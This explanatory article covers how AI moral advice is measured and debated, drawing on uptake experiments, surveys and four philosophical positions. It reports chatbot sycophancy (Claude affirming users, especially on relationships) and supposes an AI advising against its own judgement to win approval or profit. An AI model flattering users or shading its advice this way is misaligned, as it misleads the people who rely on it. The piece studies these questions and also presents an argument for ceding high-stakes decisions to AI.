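# AI moral advice: whether people follow it, and whether people and AI judge better together

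## What AI moral advice is and how its effects are measured

AI moral advice is advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system about what a person ought to do. The system recommends an action or assesses one the person is considering, and the person makes the decision. The system is usually a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, which runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large amount of text to answer in ordinary language.

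Suppose a woman learns that a close friend's husband is having an affair. She is inclined to stay out of it, but she asks a chatbot whether she should tell her friend. The chatbot says she should, because the friend is planning her life around a false belief about her marriage. One question is whether this advice changes what the woman judges or does. Another is whether her final judgement is better than her initial one. Researchers separated these questions long before ChatGPT came out in 2022. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) studied how far advice influenced people's judgements and, separately, how it affected their accuracy.

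### How many people ask

Rainie and Anderson (2026) report in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% of US adults had used an LLM in the week before a May 2026 poll, up from 52% in early 2025. Fewer people ask for personal advice, and the number varies considerably with the wording of the poll question. In a British poll of 2,000 adults, released in October 2026 by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, 21% of all adults and 42% of Generation Z adults used chatbots for personal guidance. Of those who used them this way, 54% found the chatbot more helpful than family and friends, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. In Singapore, about one in five residents seek personal advice from chatbots, according to a late 2025 survey reported in Ngo's (2026) *One in five Singaporean seek personal advice from AI chatbots*.

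The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University classes 27% of adult internet users in the United States as "AI companion users", people with significant emotional or social dealings with LLMs. In its survey of 1,000 of them, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. This implies that at least one in seven adult internet users in the country does so.

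All of this is personal advice, a wider category than moral advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from distinct users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, someone was asking what they should do in their own life. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of that group. "Ethics" was a separate category outside the top four, but the researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so the woman's question about the affair would probably have counted as "relationships". Nobody has a good count of moral questions, and any count would depend on where one draws the line between a moral problem and a personal one.

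Usage figures also don't show whether the advice has any effect. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would otherwise have asked. Asking users afterwards helps only a little. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. But people can truthfully report following advice even if they would have done the same thing without it.

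### The advice experiment

Researchers measure the effect of advice with an experiment that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant gives an initial judgement, receives advice, then gives a final judgement. Uptake is the change in a person's judgement or conduct that the advice causes.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this design to compare human and machine advisers. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw a suggested figure of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some were told that the figure came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. Because the figure was the same, any difference in how far people moved their guesses came from the label rather than the quality of the advice. The same method can be used for the affair. Participants rate from 0 to 100 how right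 it would be to tell the friend, read a verdict under one of the two labels, and then rate telling the friend again.

Comparing people's judgments before and after they receive advice has two weaknesses. People may feel bound to defend the answer they first recorded, and they may change their minds without any advice when they reconsider a hard question. Including a group that judges twice without advice controls for the second problem but not the first.

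Many experiments on moral advice therefore drop the initial judgement. Researchers randomly assign people to different advice, let each person judge once, and compare the groups. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) used this design with the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. The 1,269 participants first read an answer that argued either for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Among those who read a reasoned answer and knew it came from ChatGPT, 70% of people advised in favour of the sacrifice judged it right to push the stranger, compared with 27% of those advised against it.

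Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from the advice, so the advice caused the gap of 43 percentage points between them. Because each participant judged only once, we can't tell which individuals the advice influenced. Every participant also received some advice, so the gap is between judgments made after two opposite pieces of advice, and one of the two could have caused most of it.

Researchers can measure the effect of advice by comparing people who received it with a group that received none. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) used this comparison in an experiment on behavior. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the number, and higher numbers paid more. Honest reports average 3.5 over many rolls, so the researchers could detect lying in a group without identifying individual liars. Some participants had read advice to be honest, some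 had read advice that encouraged lying, and some had read no advice, so the researchers could measure the effect of each kind of advice against the same baseline.

### Weight of advice

Where people answer with a number and answer twice, the usual measure of uptake is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the initial judgement to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

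Say a man plans to give 20 pounds to a charity. An adviser recommends 50, and he gives 35. He has moved 15 pounds out of a possible 30, so the weight he gave the advice is 15/30 = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if he had stuck to 20 and 1 if he had given 50.

Suppose a person averages his initial estimate and the advice, weighting each by how precise he thinks it is, meaning how close he expects it to be to the truth. If he thinks the advice is r times as precise as his own estimate, his final answer is (initial + r × advice) / (1 + r). The weight of advice is then w = r / (1 + r), so an observed weight implies r = w / (1 − w), as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) sets out. A weight of 0.5 means that he considers the advice as precise as his own estimate. A weight of 0.3 gives r = 0.43, so the advice counts for less than half as much as his own estimate.

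People usually land near that lower figure. Logg and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, put the typical movement at 30–35%, although someone with a single randomly chosen adviser should generally move half way to be accurate. In the photograph experiment, the average weight was 0.45 when people believed an algorithm had produced the advice and 0.30 when they believed other people had. Individuals vary a lot around these averages. A mean of 0.30 could come from everyone moving a little, or from three people in ten adopting the advice outright while the rest ignore it. Those would be quite different findings about moral advice.

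The ratio can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, or be undefined. If the man hears "give 50" and cuts his gift to 10 out of irritation, the weight is −0.33. If he gives 60, it is 1.33. When the advice is close to the initial judgement, small changes produce large values. With advice of 22 pounds, a final gift of 25 has a weight of 2.5. When the advice equals the initial judgement, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Researchers often reset values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI suggestions in pathology, traces this practice through the literature. It does little harm in studies where people estimate body weight, but in a moral experiment it would give people who recoil from the advice the same score as people who ignore it, and those who recoil may be among the more interesting participants.

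Many moral verdicts are a plain yes or no, so people can't move part of the way toward the advice. The nearest equivalent to measuring how far they move is the share who switch when the adviser disagrees with them. Suppose 200 people judge the case of the affair, and 120 of them first say that the woman should keep quiet. The adviser recommends telling. If 30 of the 120 switch, the share is 25%, which excludes the 80 people who already agreed with the adviser. If 5% of a comparison group also switch on a second look without any advice, the uptake is closer to 20 percentage points than 25.

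### Trust, reliance and deference

None of these measures requires people to say that they trust the adviser. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat trust as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects well of the other party, and reliance as behaviour. Relying on an AI moral adviser therefore means acting on its advice. People can do this without trusting the adviser, because they also rely on systems to save time or effort. Enock and Margetts report in *Large Language Models in the UK* that 38% of the people they surveyed trust LLMs for advice on personal relationships. That figure measures an attitude, and the share who would act on such advice could be higher or lower.

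Deference is narrower than reliance. A person defers when she adopts a moral verdict because the adviser gave it, without seeing for herself why it is right. Two women might ask a chatbot whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair, and both might end up telling her. The first had not considered that the friend was about to buy a house with her husband, and she saw why silence would be wrong once the chatbot raised this. The second was tired of agonising and did what the chatbot recommended. Only the second woman deferred, although both acted the same way and had the same weight of advice.

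Removing the reasons from advice can help distinguish deference from persuasion. Krügel and colleagues gave some participants ChatGPT's recommendation without its argument. Among them, 77% judged it right to push the stranger when ChatGPT recommended doing so, compared with 23% when it did not. This gap was no smaller than the one among participants who also saw an argument. The result suggests that participants deferred to ChatGPT, but doesn't prove it, since some may have thought of their own arguments after seeing the recommendation.

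### When the adviser agrees

Unlike the advisers described so far, chatbots often don't disagree with the person. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to affirm what the user already thinks or wants. Anthropic's researchers used an automated grader to check whether Claude, in the guidance conversations, was willing to push back, held its position under challenge, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. The grader found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user had pushed back against Claude and 9% when the user had not. *Tailored to you* also describes a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, who found that advice from several LLMs was more sycophantic than advice from a crowd of people.

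The standard measures can barely detect the effects of advice that agrees with a person. If the woman leans towards silence and the chatbot tells her that silence is wise, there is no change in her answer to measure. Some experiments leave such cases out on purpose. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), a study of yes-or-no decisions, showed participants the machine's advice only when it contradicted them, because in a trial with ten students nobody had changed a decision after advice that agreed with it. That is reasonable for counting switches, but agreement can have other effects. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reports that the closer advice was to people's initial opinions, the more it raised their confidence in their final ones, even when they gave the advice no weight. If the woman was unsure about keeping quiet and is now certain, the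 chatbot has affected her, but detecting this requires asking how confident she was before and after the advice.

Experiments also differ from ordinary use in who shapes the advice. In experiments, researchers decide what the advice will be, regardless of what the participant thinks, whereas ordinary users describe the situation themselves, usually from one side, and can argue with the AI until its answer changes.

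### Why a changed judgement is not yet an improved one

The formula for weight of advice doesn't include the correct answer. In the photograph experiment, the stranger weighed 164 pounds and the advice was 163, so people who moved towards the advice generally became more accurate. If the advice had been 120 pounds, the same weight of advice, 0.45, would have made most reasonable guesses worse.

Moral experiments suggest that people can follow advice without judging or acting better. Leib and colleagues found that advice to lie made people lie more, while advice to be honest did not make them more honest. By most people's standards, the advice changed behaviour only for the worse. In the footbridge experiment, participants read opposite advice about the same act. If the question has a right answer, advice that moves people towards pushing the stranger and advice that moves them away cannot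 both improve their judgement. The rule that people should generally move half way towards an adviser comes from tasks with a checkable answer, and it is no reason to think that 35 pounds is a better gift than 20 or 50.

Calling one moral judgement better than another requires a standard of correctness, but most moral questions have no agreed answer. Given a standard, augmentation means that a person with an AI does better than the person alone, and synergy means that they also do better than the AI alone. Suppose that out of 100 cases, the person alone judges 70 correctly, the AI alone 80, and the person with the AI 76. This is augmentation but not synergy, which would require at least 81 correct judgements and depends partly on the person and the AI making mistakes on different cases. The person gets six more cases right by consulting the AI, but would have got ten more right by always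 copying its answer.

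## Four views on taking moral advice from an AI

Many philosophers would object to copying an AI's moral answers even if copying got more cases right than consulting it. Some think an AI adviser can improve a person's judgement, so long as the person's own values guide the advice. Others think a moral judgement should be the person's own, however good the adviser is. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl suspect that people rely on advice too readily because it spares them a hard choice. A few writers would let the AI decide wherever it judges better. Someone can hold more than one of these views, for instance that the advice is good and that people will misuse it.

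### An adviser that works from the user's own principles

The best-known proposal for an AI moral adviser, Giubilini and Savulescu's *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017), predates ChatGPT. It starts with people who fall short of their own moral standards. Someone who cares about the environment puts a cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of or where the rubbish goes. Someone who believes in equality makes judgements distorted by racial bias. Someone who opposes violence becomes aggressive when her blood sugar is low. Software could help all three meet their own standards without anyone first settling which standards are right.

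Their model is the "ideal observer" of the philosopher Roderick Firth, who proposed in 1952 that a moral statement is one to which an ideal observer would react in a certain way, for example with approval. Giubilini and Savulescu keep some of the six traits Firth gave this observer and change others.

| Firth's ideal observer | The artificial moral adviser |
|---|---|
| Knows every non-moral fact | Collects only the facts that the user's values make relevant |
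| Can picture and use all those facts at once | Processes far more information than a person can, within the same limit |
| Favours no particular person or thing | The same, unless the user instructs it otherwise |
| Feels no emotion that could sway its judgement | The same, though it can advise the user on which emotions fit a situation |
| Judges consistently | Gives the same advice for the same principles and the same facts |
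| Is otherwise a normal person | Is not a person, but a normal person uses it and decides |

The largest change is that the advice becomes relative to the user. When this adviser tells someone she ought to do something, it means that she ought to do it if these are her principles.

The user can state her principles, let the software work them out from her answers to questions about what is right in various situations, or pick a ready-made set, such as one prepared by Catholic or utilitarian experts. The software then gathers the relevant facts, works out how well each option satisfies the principles, and recommends the best option, perhaps with a ranking of the others. Experts also install "moral filters" that no user can remove, so that the adviser never recommends killing or stealing, for example. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that this would make the adviser useless in the rare cases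 where killing or stealing is justified.

Suppose the woman who knows about the affair has told such an adviser that honesty matters more to her than keeping the peace. It recommends telling her friend, and she recoils. Giubilini and Savulescu count this as a benefit, because she now has to change either her principle or her judgement about the case. Philosophers call agreement between the two "reflective equilibrium". In Giubilini and Savulescu's own example, a utilitarian's adviser tells him to give half his income to charity. He might decide to give a third instead, or he might abandon utilitarianism because it demands too much.

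Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that this picture gets human psychology wrong, because people don't have a stable set of principles to enter into a machine. Their priorities shift with the situation and with experience, sometimes overnight, as when someone watches the video of George Floyd's murder. By the time a user notices the change and updates her settings, she may already have acted on advice that no longer reflects her beliefs.

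Liu and colleagues' more damaging point is that deciding whether to accept the advice is another moral judgement, open to the same biases the adviser was meant to correct. They expect people to accept the advice that suits them and reject the rest, which would reduce the adviser to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". An adviser that learned from these reactions would drift further towards whatever its user already liked. The sycophancy of current chatbots gives this worry some support.

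Defenders have conceded part of this. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, a later proposal for moral assistants built on personalised language models, accepts that earlier designs overlooked how often people's values change and how often people hold values they have never put into words. The assistant therefore also has to find out what the user's values are.

Liu and colleagues also argue that anyone who can tell good moral advice from bad already has the knowledge she is asking for. That doesn't seem to follow, because recognising a good reason is often easier than thinking of it. The woman may never have considered that her friend is about to buy a house with her husband, but may see at once that it matters when someone mentions it. She still has to be willing to hear it, and the filters don't help with that. They rule out theft and murder, but most people need help with smaller and more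 self-serving mistakes.

### Questions instead of verdicts

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think Giubilini and Savulescu leave the user with too little to do. Once she has entered her values, she only has to accept or refuse the result. She doesn't need to see how the recommendation follows from her principles, so if the machine broke down, she might judge no better than before she had it. And since the machine works from the values she gave it, little in the design prompts her to question them.

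In Lara and Deckers's alternative, the user proposes an answer, the assistant examines her reasoning, and she makes the final decision. The assistant has no list of values and gives no verdict. It has six tasks: checking factual claims, clarifying concepts, finding faults in the logic, comparing the conclusion with ethical debate and common opinion, warning about conditions such as tiredness or hunger, and helping to carry out the decision.

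In the affair case, the woman might first say she should stay out of it because people are happier not knowing. The assistant could ask what evidence she has for that, and whether keeping quiet would still count as staying out of it if her friend asked her directly. It could also ask whether she would accept the same reasoning from a friend who had kept such a secret from her. It could point out that it is two in the morning. If she then decided to tell her friend, it could help her work out how.

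One working precedent was a multimedia program about Dax Cowart, a real patient with severe burns who insisted on his right to stop a treatment that others had imposed on him. Users heard from Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. At intervals, the program asked users whether his wish should prevail, then presented information that might make them reconsider. Lara later developed the proposal into a conversational bot called SocrAI in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*. Users can now get something similar by instructing an ordinary chatbot to ask questions without giving its opinion.

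It is doubtful how neutral such an assistant could be. Volkman and Gabriels point out in *AI Moral Enhancement* that testing a judgement for "ethical plausibility" brings in moral content, although Lara and Deckers present it as neutral information. Questions can also imply a moral judgement. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) describe a machine that asks a diner whether he is sure he wants the steak instead of the vegan pizza. They still favour the Socratic design, because a question at least leaves the user to supply the reason, and she may notice that she doesn't have one.

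The design is also hard on users. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai admit that thinking through a moral problem is draining and that having one's inconsistencies exposed can be infuriating. People who want a quick answer can easily find a chatbot that gives one.

### Moral judgement should be one's own

Lara and Deckers assume that reaching the right answer is only part of what matters. The philosopher Alison Hills has developed the fullest argument for this. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), she considers "pure" moral testimony, a moral claim given without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". Trusting a friend about whether animals can suffer seems fine, but many people find it odd to trust her about whether it is wrong to eat them, even if she is right and you would gain knowledge by believing her.

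Hills explains the oddity by separating moral knowledge from moral understanding. The woman could know that she ought to tell her friend because a reliable adviser told her so. To understand why, she has to grasp the reason that makes it right, and Hills defines this grasp as a set of six abilities. She can:

- follow someone else's explanation of why she should tell;
- explain it in her own words;
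- reach the conclusion herself when she has the reason;
- reach the right conclusion in a similar case, where the reasons differ somewhat;
- supply the reason when she has only the conclusion;
- supply the reason for the conclusion in the similar case.

A bare verdict doesn't give her these abilities, much as nobody learns to swim from a description. She has to practise.

Understanding is useful because it carries over to new cases. If the woman learns next year that another friend's business partner is hiding debts, her understanding will help her decide what to do. Hills also thinks that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who does it only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but he didn't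 act for the reasons that make honesty right, so Hills thinks his action is right but has no moral worth.

The argument from responsibility is that whatever the woman does, her friend may ask her why, and "the chatbot told me to" is a poor answer. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also draw on the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral reasoning. Communities work out together what is right, and they depend on members who notice when a priest, a parent or a philosopher has gone wrong. Someone who always defers is free-riding on the people who do this reasoning.

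Liu and colleagues add a point from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man is torn between going to war and staying with his mother, and thinks of asking a priest. He already knows roughly what this priest will say, so by choosing him he has partly chosen the answer. He therefore can't excuse himself by saying the adviser decided. But this is a weak reason not to ask, because he remains responsible for his choice even if he takes advice.

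#### Whether friends are a counterexample

People often take moral advice from friends, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) bases its reply to Hills on such cases. In one, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. In another, a journalist leaving for a dangerous region can't decide whether not telling her family where she is going would amount to lying. In a third, a girl can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. They all ask a friend whose judgement they trust, and accept what the friend says.

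Hills would answer that taking advice, which means weighing what the friend says, is different from simply believing it. Sliwa thinks this misdescribes why people ask. The couple will save money if it is fair to ask for more, and they know that this may be biasing their judgement. Self-interest could also bias any further reflection, so they do better to believe the friend and stop there.

Sliwa then explains the odd cases without objecting to moral testimony itself. A man who calls a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is shocking because he needs to ask. Taking one friend's word on eating meat is a mistake because the question is controversial, and an equally sensible friend might have said the opposite. A woman who consults her mother about every hard choice in order to have someone to blame has a bad motive. Ignorance, controversy and bad motives cause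 the same problems when people take advice on questions that aren't moral.

This seems to defeat any general rule against moral deference, and Hills doesn't defend such a rule. She concludes that trusting moral testimony is rarely what a virtuous person would do but is sometimes the best course for the rest of us. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) points out that disregarding reliable testimony doesn't improve one's understanding either. The woman can still work out the reasons after accepting the verdict.

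One risk of relying on an AI for moral advice is what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling", in which people who stop exercising moral judgement gradually lose it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai compare this to drivers who rely on satellite navigation and lose their sense of direction, and they argue that no gain in other skills could make up for the loss of moral judgement. This concern is partly a prediction about the effects of regular use, so arguments about single cases of advice can't settle it.

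It is also unclear how far the defence of taking moral advice from friends extends to chatbots. Sliwa's couple ask someone who has no stake in who pays for the wedding. A chatbot has no stake either, but if it tends to agree with its user, it brings the couple's bias back in. Sliwa also thinks some people are better judges of unfairness or racism because they have experienced more of it. Her *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* gives first-hand experience a role in moral understanding too. A chatbot can draw on many written accounts of such experience but has none of its own. People who bring a moral problem to a friend often want closeness more than instruction, according to Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*.

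The argument from responsibility may be stronger against chatbots than against friends. If a thousand people each ask a friend about eating meat, they will hear a range of opinions and keep disagreeing. If they all ask the same chatbot, they may hear much the same opinion, and if it is wrong, fewer people will be able to notice. Even if each person defers reasonably, the community could lose the check that Fileva values.

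### Advice as a way out of a hard choice

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl are more worried about how readily people defer than about whether deference is ever justified. In their footbridge experiment, a recommendation without an argument influenced people at least as much as one with an argument. They explain this by saying that advice offers an easy escape from a dilemma. Both options have a serious moral drawback that more thinking doesn't remove, and a recommendation lets the person stop thinking. If that is what she wants, she has little use for an argument and will accept almost any clear answer.

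People have always been able to escape this way, but chatbots make it easier. Asking a friend means admitting the problem to someone who may remember it, and people worry about being a burden. A chatbot answers at once, at any hour. People may therefore start seeking advice about choices they would once have worked through alone.

Sliwa thinks moral advice is useful precisely because it ends deliberation. But the couple in her example stop deliberating because they have reason to think their friend will judge better than they would, whereas Krügel and colleagues have in mind someone who would stop for any answer.

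These two people are hard to tell apart, because relying heavily on advice in a dilemma can be sensible. Someone who is torn has little confidence in her own judgement. If she thinks the adviser is four times as precise as she is, she should move four-fifths of the way towards its advice, according to the formula for the weight of advice. Evidence that people rely on advice too easily would have to show that they would follow a bad adviser about as readily as a good one.

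Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested something close to this with everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. Participants first dealt with an LLM that gave either sensible or irrelevant advice. The quality of that advice did not affect how persuasive the LLM's later moral advice was, which fits the suspicion that people rely on AI too easily. In another of their studies, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, but absurd reasons seemed to make it less persuasive. People do appear to consider what the adviser tells them, using a rule of thumb that the researchers describe as "this advice seems good enough".

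That is a real qualification, but perhaps a small one, because current chatbots rarely give absurd advice. A person who rejects only absurd advice would still accept advice that is plausible but wrong.

This view is also in tension with Liu and colleagues' objection to the artificial moral adviser. They expect people to accept only the advice that suits them, whereas people who merely want to escape a dilemma would accept advice in either direction. Both could be right about different people, since someone who is torn has no position to protect, while someone who has already made up her mind may want only support. If so, advice will most influence those who are least sure, and researchers could test this by asking participants how confident they are before giving them advice.

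### Letting the better judge decide

Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, believes that LLMs already judge moral questions better than the average human, according to *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*. If an AI does judge better than the person using it, her involvement can make the final judgment worse. She changes the outcome only when she disagrees with the AI, and in those cases she is more likely than the AI to be wrong.

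The person who is right in 70 cases out of 100 and the AI that is right in 80 will disagree in about 38, if the questions have yes-or-no answers and the two make their mistakes independently. The AI will be right in 24 of these (0.8 × 0.3 × 100) and the person in 14 (0.2 × 0.7 × 100). If she overrules the AI whenever they disagree, she will be right in 70 cases. If she overrules it in a random half of the disagreements, she loses 12 of the AI's 80 right answers and gains 7, which leaves her with 75. To do better than the AI, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it, so she needs some sense of when it is likely to be wrong.

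The argument also has a moral side, because the friend suffers much of the harm if the woman judges badly. The friend has good reason to want the truth about her own marriage, and less reason to care whether the woman developed her moral understanding in the process.

Lara and Deckers call this position "exhaustive enhancement" and trace it to two early writers on machine ethics. James Gips suggested in 1995 that machines might reason better about morality than humans because they are tireless, impartial, consistent and free of emotion, and that they could guide human decisions. Eric Dietrich argued in 2001 that humans are biologically unfit for morality and have an obligation to leave the world to ethical robots.

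The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a current version of the case in a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, arguing that most high-stakes decisions should be handed to AI. The systems would have to be philosophically reflective, meaning they consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. Bentham's Bulldog thinks handing over decisions to them would turn out much better than keeping humans in control or fixing today's values in place.

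Lara and Deckers raise five problems for exhaustive enhancement. People disagree about which moral theory the machine should follow. The designers or the hardware may fail. A machine can't make real moral judgements, because it lacks emotional sensitivity. Moral progress would stop, since nobody would challenge the machine's values. And morality would die out if people only obeyed the machine.

Two of these objections look weaker than they did in 2019. Lara and Deckers illustrate the lack of sensitivity with a man who is about to boil unfamiliar shellfish when one speaks to him. They thought a computer could respond only to features that someone had specified in advance. LLMs learn from examples and can react to a surprising fact that nobody listed, although this doesn't show that they feel anything. The worry about moral progress applies to a machine with fixed values. Bentham's Bulldog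 proposes one whose values change, though they might not change for the better.

The disagreement over moral theories is harder to get around, because without an agreed theory it is unclear how to test the premise that the AI judges better. Bentham's Bulldog takes this up in a sequel, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*. One proposal there is to find the method of reasoning that does best on questions with checkable answers, then apply it to philosophical questions without them. This is a reasonable bet, since careful reasoning helps in most subjects. But it assumes that skill on checkable questions carries over to moral ones, which nobody can confirm by checking the moral answers.

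An AI might also be skilled at moral reasoning without having good aims. Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* discusses the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. If the thesis is true, an AI could work out correctly what the woman ought to do and still tell her something else, because it pursues her approval or its maker's profit.

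Defenders can reply that people also disagree about moral theory, can't check their answers and sometimes argue for what suits them. Doubts about the standard therefore give the woman no reason to prefer her own verdict. But they make it harder to know that the AI's verdict is better, and the case for handing over the decision depends on knowing that.

Another difficulty with personal questions is that the AI relies on the user's account. The woman who tells it about the affair may be mistaken about what she saw, or may leave out that she has never liked the husband. Even a perfect judge can give bad advice based on a one-sided account. Telling her to stop overruling the AI would remove one source of human error, but her account could still mislead it.

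### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on how people behave. If hardly anyone changes their judgement after AI advice, Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would do little good, and a chatbot's verdicts would pose little threat to moral understanding. People's stated preference for a human adviser doesn't settle whether AI advice changes their judgement, because they may follow it anyway.

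Why people follow the advice matters as much as how often they follow it. If a woman changes her mind because the chatbot mentioned the house purchase, she has used the abilities that Hills cares about, and neither Hills nor Lara and Deckers would object much. If she changes it because she is tired of the problem, she has done what Krügel and colleagues fear. If she listens only because the chatbot agrees with her, Liu and colleagues are right and the chatbot has improved nothing.

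Even if we knew exactly how often people follow an AI's moral advice, the four views would still disagree about what makes a judgement correct. Giubilini and Savulescu measure a judgement mainly against the user's own principles, within the limits that the filters set. Those who would let the better judge decide need a standard that doesn't depend on the user, because otherwise they couldn't claim that the AI judges better than she does. Hills also cares about how the person reached the judgement. So if the woman copies a correct verdict without understanding it, she does all that the better-judge argument requires but misses part of what Hills values.

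How much it helps to keep a person involved also depends on whether she and the AI make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, the person gets 70 of 100 cases right and the AI gets 80. If she is wrong in all 20 of the cases that the AI gets wrong, and in ten others, she can never correct it, and every time she overrules it she makes things worse. If their mistakes never overlap, she is right in all 20 of the cases the AI gets wrong, and a pair that always knew whom to believe would get all 100 right. The real overlap is probably somewhere in between. LLMs learn from human writing, so they can pick up common human errors, and a sycophantic one can also pick up its user's errors during a conversation.

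## Whether people distrust AI moral advice

Most people say they would rather get moral advice from a human than from an AI. But when researchers hide the source, people tend to rate the AI's advice at least as highly as a human's, even when the human is a professional ethicist. We can't infer much from either finding about whether people follow the advice.

### What people say about AI advisers

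Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to distrust a machine that does as well as a human, or better. The usual starting point for moral questions is Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). According to Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025), Bigman and Gray found this aversion in transport, parole and healthcare, and it seemed to come from a belief that machines have no inner experience. But Bigman and Gray asked about machines that make decisions rather than give advice. Someone who doesn't want a computer to rule on her parole might not mind its advice on her friend's marriage, since she can ignore it.

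Myers and Everett ran four studies of moral advice with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In the first study, 1,008 people read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find the people hiding with it. They gave their own view, then read an adviser's recommendation and a short justification. Some were told the adviser was a human expert and others that it was an AI, but the advice was the same. People trusted the AI less than the human expert, were less willing to trust it on other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following it. The second study, with 1,030 people, found the same for more ordinary choices, such as whether to spend a week building houses for charity or keeping a lonely mother company after her operation.

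"Aversion" may be too strong a word, because people tended to rate the AI's trustworthiness above the midpoint of the seven-point scale. They trusted it somewhat, but they trusted a human more.

Human and AI advisers also both lost trust when they gave utilitarian advice, which favours whatever does the most good overall, and recommended deliberately killing one person to save several. This was partly because many participants disagreed with the advice, but some distrust remained after Myers and Everett adjusted for this disagreement. In the second study, the remaining distrust was greater for human advisers than for AIs.

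People may have been more forgiving of the AI because they expected it to be utilitarian, and they were more surprised when it wasn't. In the last study, 377 people compared four advisers without knowing which were human. 48.5% thought the one who always favoured the sacrifice was the most likely to be an AI, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Myers and Everett think this expectation may partly explain why people are averse to AI in moral matters. They also see a possible use for the expectation, because an AI could raise an option that a human adviser would be too embarrassed to mention.

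People distrusted the AI even when they agreed with its advice. They expected more disagreement with it in future than people who had agreed with a human expected with that human, as though the AI had been right by luck. This expectation may matter little in practice, since in Landes and colleagues' experiment, irrelevant advice from an LLM didn't make its later advice less persuasive.

#### Deciding what is right and enforcing a rule

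People mind AI less when someone else has already settled the moral question. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, asked 302 US residents to imagine a clothing company that wants to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. Some read that the company had adopted labour standards and needed someone to enforce them, while others read that it needed someone to decide what the standards should be. Participants then rated whether a human or an AI would bring about more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (fully favouring the human) to 100 (fully favouring the AI).

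The average was 46.9 for enforcing standards and 34.5 for setting them. The sample clearly preferred the human for setting standards. For enforcing them, the average was only about one standard error below the midpoint, so the sample as a whole leaned neither way. But the standard deviation was 38 points, so many individuals must have put the slider near one end or the other.

When participants explained their answers, 35% of those considering enforcement mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those considering what the standards should be. Those considering standards were more likely to say that moral situations need a human (52%, compared with 33%).

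Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people prefer an AI over a human for enforcing rules. They base this on their other four studies, in which each participant read about only one overseer. In one, people rated a bank 5.24 out of 7 when an AI checked its ethical compliance and 4.21 when a human did. But these scenarios gave the company's executives a financial reason to ignore violations, which made the human overseer look worse. The preference for the AI disappeared in the clothing study, where participants compared the two directly.

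None of these participants was choosing an adviser, so the results bear on moral advice only indirectly. They suggest that the woman who knows about the affair might let a chatbot check whether keeping quiet fits her own principles, but resist its verdict on what she ought to do. That would favour an adviser like Giubilini and Savulescu's, which works from the user's values. However, the company that sells the chatbot may want to keep her as a customer, so she shouldn't assume that commercial motives have no influence on the advice.

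### What people think when they don't know the source

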